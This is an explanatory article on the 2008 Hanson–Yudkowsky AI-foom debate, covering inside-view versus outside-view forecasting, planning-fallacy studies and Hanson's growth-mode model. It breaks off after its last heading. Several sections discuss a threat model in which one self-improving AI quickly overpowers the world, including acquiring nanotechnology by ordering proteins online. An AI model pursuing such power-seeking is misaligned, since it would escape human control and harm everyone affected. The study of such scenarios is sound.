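# The 2008 AI-foom debate and the clash of inside-view and outside-view forecasting

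## What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

In the AI-foom debate, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how machine intelligence would arrive. They held most of the debate in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning that they then shared. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI would at some point improve itself so fast, over weeks or even hours, that it far surpassed everything else in the world. He called this "foom". Hanson thought it very unlikely. He also expected machines to transform the world, but through an economy in which many firms and machines grew together. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of some 730 pages, consists mostly of their posts, many of which concern the prior question of how to forecast an event that has never happened.

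Hanson, an associate professor at George Mason University, had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. According to a note in Reason magazine, he did AI research from 1984 to 1993. In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His chief concern there was "Friendly AI", the problem of building a powerful AI whose goals are good for people.

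### How the debate ran

The two already disagreed by October 2005. Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that no past situation resembled the arrival of AI closely enough to forecast from. Hanson (2005) replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that a comparison can be useful without so close a match.

The exchange on the blog began on 20 June 2008, when Hanson posted *Outside View of Singularity*. He forecast the next great change in the economy from the record of earlier ones, and his forecast did not include an AI that takes over the world from a basement. Yudkowsky (2008) replied with three posts in three days. The first, *The Outside View's Domain*, opens with a passage from Plato in which Socrates infers the survival of the soul from the way sleep and waking follow each other.

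The main series started on 12 November and ran through December, with the two men mostly taking turns. Carl Shulman wrote two guest posts on brain emulation and James Miller wrote one more. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a larger share of their world than the first farmers or the first industrialists had controlled of theirs. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. Before the debate 45 people were for and 40 against; afterwards 32 were for and 33 against, and many more were undecided. The moderator called the count highly unscientific. Hanson came out ahead but thought this probably had little to do with him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

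MIRI published the book two years later. It contains the posts, the Jane Street transcript, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report by Yudkowsky.

### From Good's argument to foom

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set out the underlying idea in 1965, in a paragraph that Yudkowsky quotes in full in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". When Hanson wrote as if the idea were Yudkowsky's own, Yudkowsky told him that the credit belonged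 to Good.

Good's argument implies that machine intelligence would increase, but not how fast. A machine that designs a better machine may need a year for the first step and ten for the second, in which case the explosion would peter out. In his report, Yudkowsky identifies the open problem as whether an AI that uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence gets sustained returns. Good's argument also leaves open how many machines would take part. A thousand laboratories could trade improvements, or one laboratory could run ahead of the rest.

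The mechanism Yudkowsky had in mind was recursive self-improvement, in which a system uses its abilities to improve those same abilities, so that each gain helps produce the next. He gave the example of an AI with a seemingly ordinary programming task, writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI stores its own memories with the old algorithm, it can switch to the new one and tackle the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky insisted that this differs from human inventions such as farming and science, which changed what people knew and how they worked but left the brain's circuitry as it was.

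In the same post, dated 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky defined a "fast" rise as one that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By "foom" he meant that the AI would become "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and could produce in a short time technology that would take humans decades. He thought this would probably include full molecular nanotechnology, which the AI might get by ordering custom proteins over the internet from suppliers who deliver within 72 hours.

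The rise is also local, meaning that the rapid growth stays inside one project. In a global takeoff, many projects or the whole economy share it. Yudkowsky described a local takeoff as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he admitted he had stolen. A small team finds a few deep insights, adds them to what others have published, and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. At Jane Street, Hanson gave an example of a global takeoff in which software copies of human brains run twenty times faster than the originals, but no team can make its copies more cheaply than the others. The economy then grows much faster than before, but no team gets far ahead of the others.

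Hanson objected to both the speed and the locality of foom, although Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the speed while Hanson objected to the locality. On 30 November, Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's scenario as an AI that goes from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, and he singled out the growth rate as the hardest part to believe. It troubled him because a week is far less time than competing teams need to prepare or react, which connects his doubt about speed to his doubt about locality. Rivals who need months to notice an advance and copy it cannot catch an AI that needs days. If growth is slower, they can buy the advance, imitate it or hire away the people who made it, and the lead shrinks.

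In an earlier exchange, they came close to a shared model of this. On 16 November Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others, such as how easily information leaks between rivals and how much depends on a few crucial design choices. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added others, including "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to produce more. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why an AI should build on its own successes any better than a human team that makes tools.

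### Common ground and the gap in probability

On 18 November, in a post called "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed what he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and it already deserved attention. It would more likely than not appear within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades. The two feasible routes were to program it directly, using a few big insights and many small ones, or to scan a human brain and run it as software, known as whole brain emulation. Some people should be working on how to make such machines friendly. Many people said silly things on the subject, and it was better to ignore them than to believe the opposite of what they said.

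On method, Hanson conceded more than his later reputation for relying on trends would suggest. He agreed that mathematics and deep insights, especially about probability, can be powerful compared with fitting trends and drawing crude analogies, and that long-term historical trends are only weak evidence about the future.

Hanson and Yudkowsky differed modestly over which route to AI would succeed first. Hanson guessed brain emulation, which he estimated from trends would take two to six decades, while most older AI researchers thought direct programming was many decades from success. Yudkowsky favoured direct programming. They disagreed much more about the chance that one hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

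The second number was Hanson's estimate of Yudkowsky's opinion, and it was probably too low. Yudkowsky did not dispute it in his printed reply, but two weeks later he wrote that a fast, local rise in capability was "likely" at some point in the development of AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who reviewed the book in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), also understood him to find the scenario reasonably likely, provided civilisation did not collapse first. The actual gap between the two men's estimates may therefore have been much wider than a factor of ten.

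Hanson also expected machine intelligence to transform the economy. In a magazine article of June 2008 he predicted that our grandchildren's economy would follow a break with the past more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He then said on the blog that this was a bit too bold, and that his last draft had claimed only that the break might be just as dramatic. He also forecast that June that the economy would double within weeks after the next transition. In his 2013 report Yudkowsky described a position that he roughly attributed to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. On this view, any single AI contributes only a tiny fraction of all progress in computer science, so AI improves mainly through the work of the whole world economy, and growth speeds up gradually as machines take over more of the thinking. At Jane Street Hanson granted that growth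 could become very quick on a world scale, but said, "The issue is, how local will it be?"

If one AI can overpower everyone else, its goals decide what happens to the rest of the world, so the most urgent task is to get those goals right before anyone switches it on. Yudkowsky thought foom could turn out well or badly, depending on the AI's goals. Hanson agreed that if one AI could overpower everyone else, and there was no way to stop others from trying to build it, the only reasonable strategy was to be first with a friendly AI. He also told the Jane Street audience that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody should be working on the problem. But he worried that such a dramatic story drew attention away from more likely upheavals. He also saw a danger in the plan itself, because a project that announces its AI will take over the world may provoke serious conflict in a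 world where no AI can easily do so.

### The inside view and the outside view

The two probabilities came from two ways of making a forecast, the inside view and the outside view. The names come from psychology, and Hanson opened his June post with the definitions from Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). A forecaster who takes the inside view studies the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the obstacles and the ways things might unfold. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets those details aside, picks a set of past cases that resemble this one in the ways that matter, called the reference class, and bases the forecast on their statistics.

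Daniel Kahneman had encountered the difference between the inside and outside views in his own work. In 1976 he was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took another eight years to finish.

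Controlled studies find the same pattern, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Yudkowsky had described some of them in *Planning Fallacy*, an essay he wrote before the debate. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. They correctly recalled finishing similar work one day before the deadline when asked, but had not used this in their predictions. Imagining a task in more detail can make predictions less accurate. In an experiment described in LessWrong's *Outside view*, students who pictured where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before.

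Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, give the fullest numbers. They telephoned 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked each when they would finish. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could. In a later experiment, the optimistic bias disappeared when the researchers had people connect their past experience to the new prediction.

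The thesis study also partly supports the inside view. The students' predictions correlated at 0.77 with their actual completion times, so those who expected to take longer generally did. Knowing their own projects helped the students predict who would be slower, even though it led them to underestimate how long they would take overall.

Both men accepted these findings but disagreed about how widely they apply. A student can easily choose a reference class for this year's essay because it is much like last year's. Buehler and colleagues observed that in other cases past instances seem too different from one another for people to compare meaningfully, and Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the value of the outside view depends on choosing the class properly. For the arrival of machine intelligence, Hanson chose the few times the world economy's growth had suddenly sped up. Yudkowsky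 replied that for something so new, the choice of class already rests on a theory of causes, and that he would rather argue about the causes directly. Häggström described Hanson's approach as induction, which finds a pattern in the past and extends it, and Yudkowsky's as deduction, which combines mechanisms to derive things nobody has yet seen.

The disagreement embarrassed them both, Yudkowsky especially. They knew the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that two ideally rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot go on holding different estimates if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Häggström doubted that the theorem shows either man was irrational, since rational people need not start from the same prior beliefs. But it helps to explain why they spent so much of the debate on each other's reasoning. Hanson relied on concepts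 that economists had tested for decades on many kinds of growth. Yudkowsky's concepts were largely his own and had no such record, so Hanson held that the burden of proof was on Yudkowsky. Hanson had also warned in June that people who prefer the inside view always find reasons why their case is an exception. Yudkowsky answered that a machine able to redesign its own mind really would be an exception.

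## When past cases are a guide

The argument over method began three years before the blog debate. On 11 October 2005, Hanson posted an extract from a book review to extropy-chat, a mailing list about the future of technology. The extract included Kahneman and Lovallo's conclusion that, when people apply both methods with equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". Hanson asked whether the same held for technology, and whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that will produce an innovation instead of looking up how long similar innovations took.

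Yudkowsky replied the same day that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought the method needs past cases that are very nearly independent and identically distributed, like repeated flips of one coin. He considered anything looser an analogy, and thought people tend to choose analogies after deciding what they want to conclude.

Hanson sketched a comparison that would need much weaker conditions. A forecaster would collect past cases in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing like it had ever happened, then count how many of the events occurred and how long they took. Even someone who knew nothing else about AI would then have a first estimate, which a regression on other features of the predictions could refine.

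Yudkowsky said that this could not be done. When Kahneman's team wrote its curriculum, anyone could see which earlier projects to compare it with, but Hanson, he argued, had made up his class with a fair idea of what it would show. Hanson could as easily have chosen all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had compiled a list of cases either, and anyone who tried would remember successes or failures depending on their thesis. Yudkowsky declined to say what makes a class obvious, because people could bend any criterion he named in their own favour.

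Someone with no stake in AI could address his worry about bias by gathering old predictions by a fixed rule and having strangers score them. His refusal to define "obvious" is harder to fix, because two people who find different reference classes obvious have no way to settle their disagreement. By 2008 he was pressing Hanson on the same problem.

### Plato and the candle

In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson warned about people who claim their case is an exception. He wrote that errors pile up quickly when people reason about details, and that people keep doing so because it lets them show off what they know. He compared their excuses to those of the dotcom enthusiasts, who had said the old rules no longer applied, and he advised "a wary open mind".

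This warning can be used to dismiss good objections as well as bad ones. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem in his parable *The Outside View's Domain*, where Plato argues that the living come from the dead as waking comes from sleep. Phaecrinon objects that these are different things, and Plato answers that every manager of a late software project says the same. When Phaecrinon points out that Kahneman compared things almost as alike as flips of one coin, Plato accuses him of dwelling on differences again.

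Phaecrinon's counterexample is engineering. Very few of the possible arrangements of metal, tubes and fuel will land on the Moon, but engineers found one by calculating from the parts, before any crewed craft had landed there. Plato makes the good point that we trust engineers because their calculations have worked before. On this account, a forecaster may use the inside view only where the outside view shows that it has succeeded, and nobody in 2008 had a record of successful calculations about self-improving minds. Phaecrinon answers that Plato has now admitted one limit to his rule, so they may as well discuss its other limits. He also uses the outside view himself, arguing that Greek philosophers who reasoned from resemblance have a poor record.

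Then he brings in a candle, which burns down, goes out and does not light again the next day. He asks why life and death should resemble sleep and waking more than they resemble a candle. Plato finds it self-evident that life is a cyclical process and Phaecrinon does not, so neither has anything further to say to the other. He thinks that if they argued about what happens inside a living body, they would at least be arguing about something they could test.

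Yudkowsky conceded a good deal to the outside view. His character Phaecrinon admits that reasoning about the internal workings of an unfamiliar process is far less certain than an outside view of Christmas shopping, and that only extremely lopsided support justifies even a tentative conclusion. Plato, who speaks last, says that two people who argue about causes may be "only coming to agreement on folly", and that either of two clashing outside views could still beat the best inside view.

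One reader commenting on the post put the difficulty in terms of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let H be the hypothesis, I the background facts that place the case in a class, and D the remaining details. Then

P(H | D, I) ∝ P(H | I) × P(D | H, I)

A forecaster who takes the outside view in its purest form stops at P(H | I), the frequency in the class. But no rule fixes which facts belong in I and which in D, and moving a fact from one to the other changes the forecast even though the forecaster has learned nothing new. For example, life belongs in a class with sleep if I includes "alternates with its opposite", but with candles if I includes "uses up its fuel".

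So choosing a reference class means judging which facts matter, though that does not always require a theory of causes. With records of a thousand student essays, a forecaster can check whether the subject, the length or the student's own history predicts lateness, without knowing why students are late. Hanson's growth series has only three or four jumps, so nearly any grouping fits, and a forecaster needs a reason from outside the data to prefer one. Another reader compared forecasting from the series to predicting the next Miss World's shoe size from those of the last four winners.

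In *Parsing The Parable* (2008), Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had replied with "a long Jesus-like parable" instead of plain speech. Hanson had never said that his outside view was the only one or the best, or that it trumped every inside view. He thought inside and outside views were typically about equally valuable. He also agreed that a statistician must judge which cases to include, which variables to use and what sort of model to fit, so more uncertainty leads to more disagreement.

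But uncertainty also damages inside views. A modeller who does not know the parameter values has to pick a distribution for them, and can keep only the few factors that seem most important. Hanson therefore saw no general rule that inside views improve relative to outside views as uncertainty grows. This is a sound answer to the parable, because Yudkowsky had shown that outside views get worse as the new thing gets stranger, but not that inside views get worse more slowly.

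In the comments under the parable, Hanson asked whether any social scientists were still reading, since Yudkowsky had in effect put their work on a par with Plato's argument about sleep. Yudkowsky replied that he doubted the step from human economies to machine minds, not economics itself. He argued that a weak step weakens the whole argument, because "a deep principle times a surface analogy equals a surface analogy".

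### The weak inside view

When the two men met at a conference in Oxford, Hanson suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth curves. Yudkowsky was surprised, because it had never occurred to him that his theory ought to produce numbers. In "The Weak Inside View", posted on 18 November 2008, he tried to explain why the theory did not, and admitted that he had worked out the explanation partly after the fact.

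Yudkowsky thought the right forecasting method depends on the problem. If every part behaves in a precisely known way, engineers can calculate a result that nobody has seen, such as the path of the first moon rocket. He called this the strong inside view. If people have tried the same sort of thing many times, are usually too optimistic and keep meeting unforeseen trouble, the forecaster should take the outside view and ignore any reasons why this time will be different. When something is new and the causes at work have themselves changed, he thought neither method works and the best anyone can do is the weak inside view. The forecaster pictures the causes and draws loose, qualitative conclusions, but only when the support strongly favors one side. Yudkowsky was willing to say "Things should speed up here", but not that a doubling time would halve.

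To decide whether a trend would continue under new conditions, Yudkowsky asked what produces it and whether that is about to change. His example was Moore's law, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2008 he would not have bet against anyone who extended the trend to 2015. The futurist Ray Kurzweil seemed to extend it much further, past the point where a thousand dollars buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky objected that human engineers produce Moore's law, and that all the data come from a period when their neurons ran at a constant speed. If better-designed minds that think a million times faster replaced those engineers, he argued, progress ought to speed up, and he would be "downright indignant" if it slowed down.

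The test is a good one, and applying it requires much less than a full theory. A forecaster needs to know only what drives the trend and that the driver is about to change. Predicting what happens next is harder. By 2008 chip designers already depended on computers, so each generation of chips was helping to produce the next, yet the doubling time had not shortened. Presumably each step was also harder than the one before, which offset the gains from better tools. A millionfold increase in thinking speed would probably outweigh this growing difficulty, but a foom would have to start with modest gains, which might not be enough.

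Yudkowsky wondered how the two methods, extending a trend and reasoning about a change in its causes, had fared when they clashed in the past, but he could not think of a historical case. He also asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the growth series broke off. Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half, or "only one or two bits of surprise".

Hanson trusted the trend less than his reputation suggests, so the series alone cannot explain why he gave a suddenly all-powerful AI less than a 1% chance. Suppose such an AI could appear only if the series broke. If Hanson gave a break a 25% chance, he must have thought that even after a break, the chance of such an AI was below 4%. He needed other reasons for an estimate that low, and his main one was that rivals learn from each other more easily than they used to.

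### Hammers and hemlock

Hanson disliked the contrast between surface resemblances and deep causes. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", posted the day after "The Weak Inside View", he proposed to talk instead about abstractions, meaning descriptions that keep some details and drop others. To find the energy of a hammer's blow, for example, we need its length, the mass of its head and how much it recoils, but to judge it as a wall decoration, we need its texture and colour. A mask with the same texture and colour is deeply similar to the hammer if we are decorating a room, but only superficially similar if we want to know how hard it is to carry around. Hanson therefore judged an abstraction by whether it suits the purpose, and he held that the study of innovation and economic growth had produced suitable ones for the arrival of machine minds.

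In his reply, "Whence Your Abstractions?", Yudkowsky asked where such descriptions come from. When we use an abstraction to predict, we treat certain things as alike. To call human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities", he wrote, "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He distinguished groupings based on noticed similarities from groupings based on causes, using Socrates as an example. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other people, or from his biochemistry, since the coniine in hemlock disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle. A chemist who knew how organic molecules behave could make the second prediction without ever having seen anyone drink hemlock.

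Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's hammer example. Hanson had said that volume and mass determine how hard a tool is to carry in a kit. But a thin pin ten feet long has little volume or mass and would still be very awkward to carry. Yudkowsky argued that everyone sees this at once because they picture themselves trying to get the pin into the bag, and that Hanson's list of variables had also come from a causal picture.

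The pin example is good evidence that people consult such pictures when they choose what to compare, at least for objects they know well. The hemlock example supports Yudkowsky less well. The chemist is confident because other chemists have already observed a great many molecules. This is Plato's point about engineers again, that a causal model is only as trustworthy as the record of its parts. People also knew that hemlock kills long before anyone had heard of coniine. In 2008 some parts of Yudkowsky's picture of AI, such as the speed of processors, had a record of this kind, but his central concept of optimization power, the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities, did not.

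Hanson wrote in the comments that his own concepts were "not just some arbitrary list of prior events". He restated foom in the language of growth theory, as a largely self-contained system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge and which suddenly grows faster because a channel of feedback has widened. He pointed out that economists already had well-tested concepts for systems like that.

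### How much testing is enough

On 3 December, in "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson made this into a rule. He argued that people invent theories far too easily, so they should test new ones on nearby matters, where evidence is plentiful, and apply only the successful ones to distant questions. Someone who proposes that a new kind of matter fills the voids of space, for example, should first look for some nearby. Companies sometimes asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the far future. He said yes, but told them to test the markets first on topics where many forecasts come due quickly and other methods are available for comparison.

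Yudkowsky asked how the rule would have worked before human beings existed, and which abstractions, already tested by then, would have let an observer predict human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence "to do a decent job". The rule can therefore leave a forecaster unable to predict the largest changes. But an untested theory would not necessarily have helped. Two weeks earlier, when he described the origin of life, Yudkowsky had declined to claim that he would have guessed what the first self-copying molecule would lead to.

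He answered more fully on 4 December in "Underconstrained Abstractions". He argued that passing a test often supports a concept less than its users think, because many different theories fit the same data. In one well-known model of growth from Hanson's own field, people make new ideas by combining three old ones. N ideas can form N!/(3!(N−3)!) combinations, or 161,700 for a hundred ideas and about 166 million for a thousand. Soon there are more combinations than anyone can explore, so the pace of growth depends on the number of explorers. Even if this fits the record of economic growth, the record bears only on the model's claim that ideas outnumber the people who could exploit them. Any other theory with that claim would fit equally well, so the record is no evidence that people think by combining ideas in threes.

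Moore's law has the same weakness. The number of transistors on a chip may depend on the passage of time, on growing spending on factories and research, or on the work of researchers who think at a certain speed. The historical data support all three accounts, but the accounts give different forecasts once researchers start to think faster, which was the case in dispute. A forecaster can also get the trend right and misapply it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated from the growth of computing power that AI should arrive around the time of Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate. The supercomputers of 2008 were more powerful than he had expected, but AI had not arrived.

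This argument weakens everyone's abstractions, including Yudkowsky's, since his reading of Moore's law is just one of the three. Hanson replied that he had asked for "vetted" concepts, meaning ones that many researchers had worked with for years and tested against data and rival concepts. He had never asked for verification, which is a very high standard.

Yudkowsky then asked Hanson to suppose that the computers of 1970 could already have run a researcher as capable as a human, at human speed. He asked whether Moore's law would have gone differently from then on, and which vetted abstractions Hanson would use to answer. Hanson pointed to his own 1998 paper, which added machine workers to one of the simplest standard growth models, and called it "an early and crude attempt". Yudkowsky read it and found that it treated the machines only as cheap labour and included nothing about minds that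 think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions one can add to a standard model before it no longer counts as vetted.

Hanson explained that economists usually begin with a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers, their hours, their speed and their training. Yudkowsky objected that these are not interchangeable, since nine women cannot have a baby in one month. But he argued that someone whose chips become a hundred times faster can run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many, or do some mixture of the two. They will choose whatever works best, so the gain must be at least as large as if time itself had sped up a hundredfold. Hanson allowed that a model could reasonably give workers' speed its own effect on research.

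Yudkowsky's lower bound holds only if thinking is what limits research. Experiments and chip factories don't run faster when researchers think faster. Still, he and Hanson made more progress here than in most of their exchanges about method. Hanson's standard turned out to be a matter of degree, since his own model of machine workers was new and only its parts were familiar. When Yudkowsky expressed his causal argument as a change to a standard model, Hanson treated it as an ordinary question about how to write the equations.

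### Checking a model that gives no numbers

Most of Yudkowsky's claims were not of that kind, and Hanson questioned how much weight they deserved. Yudkowsky had argued that under most assumptions a self-improving AI either makes hardly any progress or improves explosively. In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" Hanson imagined a firm that makes the same argument to investors. The firm has studied many models of demand for its product. In nearly all of them, demand grows either slowly, and the investors lose most of their million dollars, or fast, and they earn billions. The firm concludes that even a 0.1% chance of fast growth makes it a good investment. Hanson answered that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. Explosive growth may occur in half of the models considered and still almost never happen in practice.

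Yudkowsky replied that no universal law of diminishing returns can forbid such growth, because Microsoft and Google exist. That is true, but Hanson had claimed only that such growth is rare, and that finding a model that produces an explosion is poor evidence that one will occur.

Events can still refute a qualitative model if it rules some outcomes out. On 3 December Yudkowsky had published a list of outcomes that should not happen if his analysis was right. One was an AI that improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then gets stuck. Another was an AI that its programmers push smoothly to human level and somewhat beyond, without it ever understanding its own workings or setting off an intelligence explosion. He also ruled out what he took to be Hanson's expectation, a large population of specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills and grow powerful only together.

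With these commitments, Yudkowsky answered much of the complaint that a theory without numbers cannot be wrong, because an observer could recognise any of the three outcomes without a date or a growth rate. Some vagueness remains. If a machine is far better than a very smart human at some tasks and worse than a child at others, it is unclear whether it has reached the level in question. Yudkowsky also set no deadline after which the absence of a foom would count against him. He offered no measure of "lopsided" support, so the forecaster also decides whether the evidence is strong enough to make the forecast.

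### Reference class tennis

A user called taw restarted the argument in January 2010 on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had moved his writing. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* (2010), taw argued that belief in a coming singularity belongs with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and that these have a success rate of 0%. He argued much the same about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, on the grounds that everything that has ever promised eternal life has failed. Hanson had sketched a similar study in 2005, but taw gave a result without collecting the data.

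Yudkowsky replied with the same kind of argument. He put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, gave that class a success rate of zero, and told taw it was his move. He called this exchange "reference class tennis". Another user then pointed out that for most of human history the future really was much like the past.

A reader named Rolf Andreassen made a serious attempt to find a class for cryonics. He grouped it with heart transplants and CPR, as techniques that bring people back from what doctors used to consider irreversible death. He then objected that his examples all concerned the heart, which is a pump, whereas cryonics has to preserve a brain. To judge whether he had the right class, he had to think about how hearts and brains work. A user called Roko gave a general explanation. When we group things by features we can see, we hope they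 also share the hidden features that determine what happens next. A simple boundary, drawn without much thought, at least makes it hard to cheat, but different simple boundaries pick out different hidden features. Roko thought cryonics resembled religion in some ways and heart transplants in others.

Yudkowsky set out his own view in February, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). A conversation-halter was his term for an argument that tries to stop people from arguing any further. He granted that stopping is sometimes right. We can predict when a student will finish the next piece of homework from the last few, and ignore the student's explanation of why this time is different, because we have already seen plenty of similar cases. Hanson's data were the dates and doubling times of a few growth modes, from animal brains to industry. Yudkowsky asked how anyone knew that these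 were the relevant facts, and that further thought about the inside of a self-improving AI would only make the forecast worse. As far as he could see, the evidence for that came from cases like the homework.

Yudkowsky identified a real gap, since the results on essays and shopping can be applied to the future of civilisation only by putting both in the same class, and that step is in dispute. He added that people can use the classes to explain any outcome once it has happened. After a foom, everyone would say that it had been like the origin of life. After a worldwide acceleration, they would say that it had been like farming. If nothing happened, they would compare the whole affair to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

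The evidence extends beyond homework, however. One commenter cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had found that simple statistical models generally beat experts on political forecasts, and that experts with a grand theory did particularly badly. Yudkowsky, who had not read Tetlock's book, replied that such experts have dreadful incentives, and that he would be suspicious of any simple formula for the fall of the Soviet Union that someone constructed afterwards. Tetlock's result should worry anyone who forecasts world events from their own theory, although it concerns human politics, not a new kind of mind.

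Hanson thought Yudkowsky had treated him unfairly. He had spent more time than almost anyone on Yudkowsky's arguments, and had continued long after the June 2008 post, so he could hardly be trying to end the discussion. He also agreed that the inside and outside views are the ends of a continuum. People nearer the outside end use surface features whose value is widely known, while those nearer the inside end use features internal to the case and longer chains of inference. He cared mainly about how well grounded the abstractions were. People later used "outside view" in so many senses that Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 to replace it with more precise terms, according to LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* (2021).

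Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to halt discussion, but said the June post had done so by attributing disagreement to a wish to show off. Hanson suggested that they discuss each abstraction frankly, including what it leaves out and how well it has served earlier users, and he named "intelligence" and "self-improving" as the ones Yudkowsky should defend. Yudkowsky had "no problem with it phrased that way". He suggested stripping the labels from the past events, listing the bare facts and seeing how much they imply about the new case. He expected the bare facts about farming to imply very little about self-improving AI.

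They soon disagreed again, this time over whether it is safe to send radio messages to aliens. Hanson said the obvious outside view was the record of earlier contacts. Yudkowsky asked why one should not plot how contacts have become more peaceful as technology advanced, and extend the trend to predict very peaceful aliens. He suspected that in such cases people look for a reference class that supports what they already believe.

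## World economic growth as a guide to the next transition

Hanson had worked out the statistics of his reference class ten years before the debate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) treated human history as a single curve of world product, the total value of everything people produce. Earlier researchers had fitted such curves with one formula for continual acceleration. Hanson supposed instead that the economy goes through very long periods of growth at a constant rate, called growth modes, and switches to a far higher rate between one mode and the next.

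### Fitting two million years of growth

The May 2000 revision uses 54 estimates of world product, from two million years ago to the year 2000. Economic historians have estimated output directly for only the last century or two. For earlier dates, Brad De Long, an economic historian at Berkeley, had converted population estimates into output, reasoning that most people lived near subsistence. Hanson used De Long's series but replaced its oldest population figures with two newer ones, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC.

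The simplest version of the model adds several exponentials together:

Y(t) = c₁ · 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ · 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each D is a doubling time and each c is a starting size. A fast-growing term can start so small that it makes no visible difference for thousands of years, but once it overtakes the slower terms, the whole economy grows at its rate. With four terms, the average error was 1.8%. One term, which had a doubling time of 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903, was hard to interpret. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

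Hanson therefore preferred a version with three terms and a more flexible way of combining them, which economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES). It joins an old mode of size x to a new mode of size y like this:

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If the exponent *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. If *a* is very large, the total is the larger of the two, and growth jumps when the new mode overtakes the old. As *a* falls towards zero, the change becomes more gradual. An exponent above 1 means that the new mode mostly replaces the old one, and one below 1 means that each makes the other more valuable. Hanson's fit gave 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. He found this plausible because hunters and farmers competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, which in turn improved farming.

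The exponent also determines how fast the economy grows during the transition. The economy's growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a, so it is halfway between the two when the modes are equal in size.

Hanson's preferred fit gives these figures:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Halvings of the doubling time since the previous mode | Doublings of size |
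|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 |

Hanson's curve had an average error of 1.7%. The best hyperbola, a curve that accelerates continually and reaches infinity on a definite date, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Hanson's curve ought to fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers (three sizes, three doubling times and two exponents) where a hyperbola has two or three. Still, hyperbolas have a poor record of predicting dates. In a well-known one from 1960, the world's population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the critical date at 2052,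 give or take ten years.

### A doubling time of two weeks

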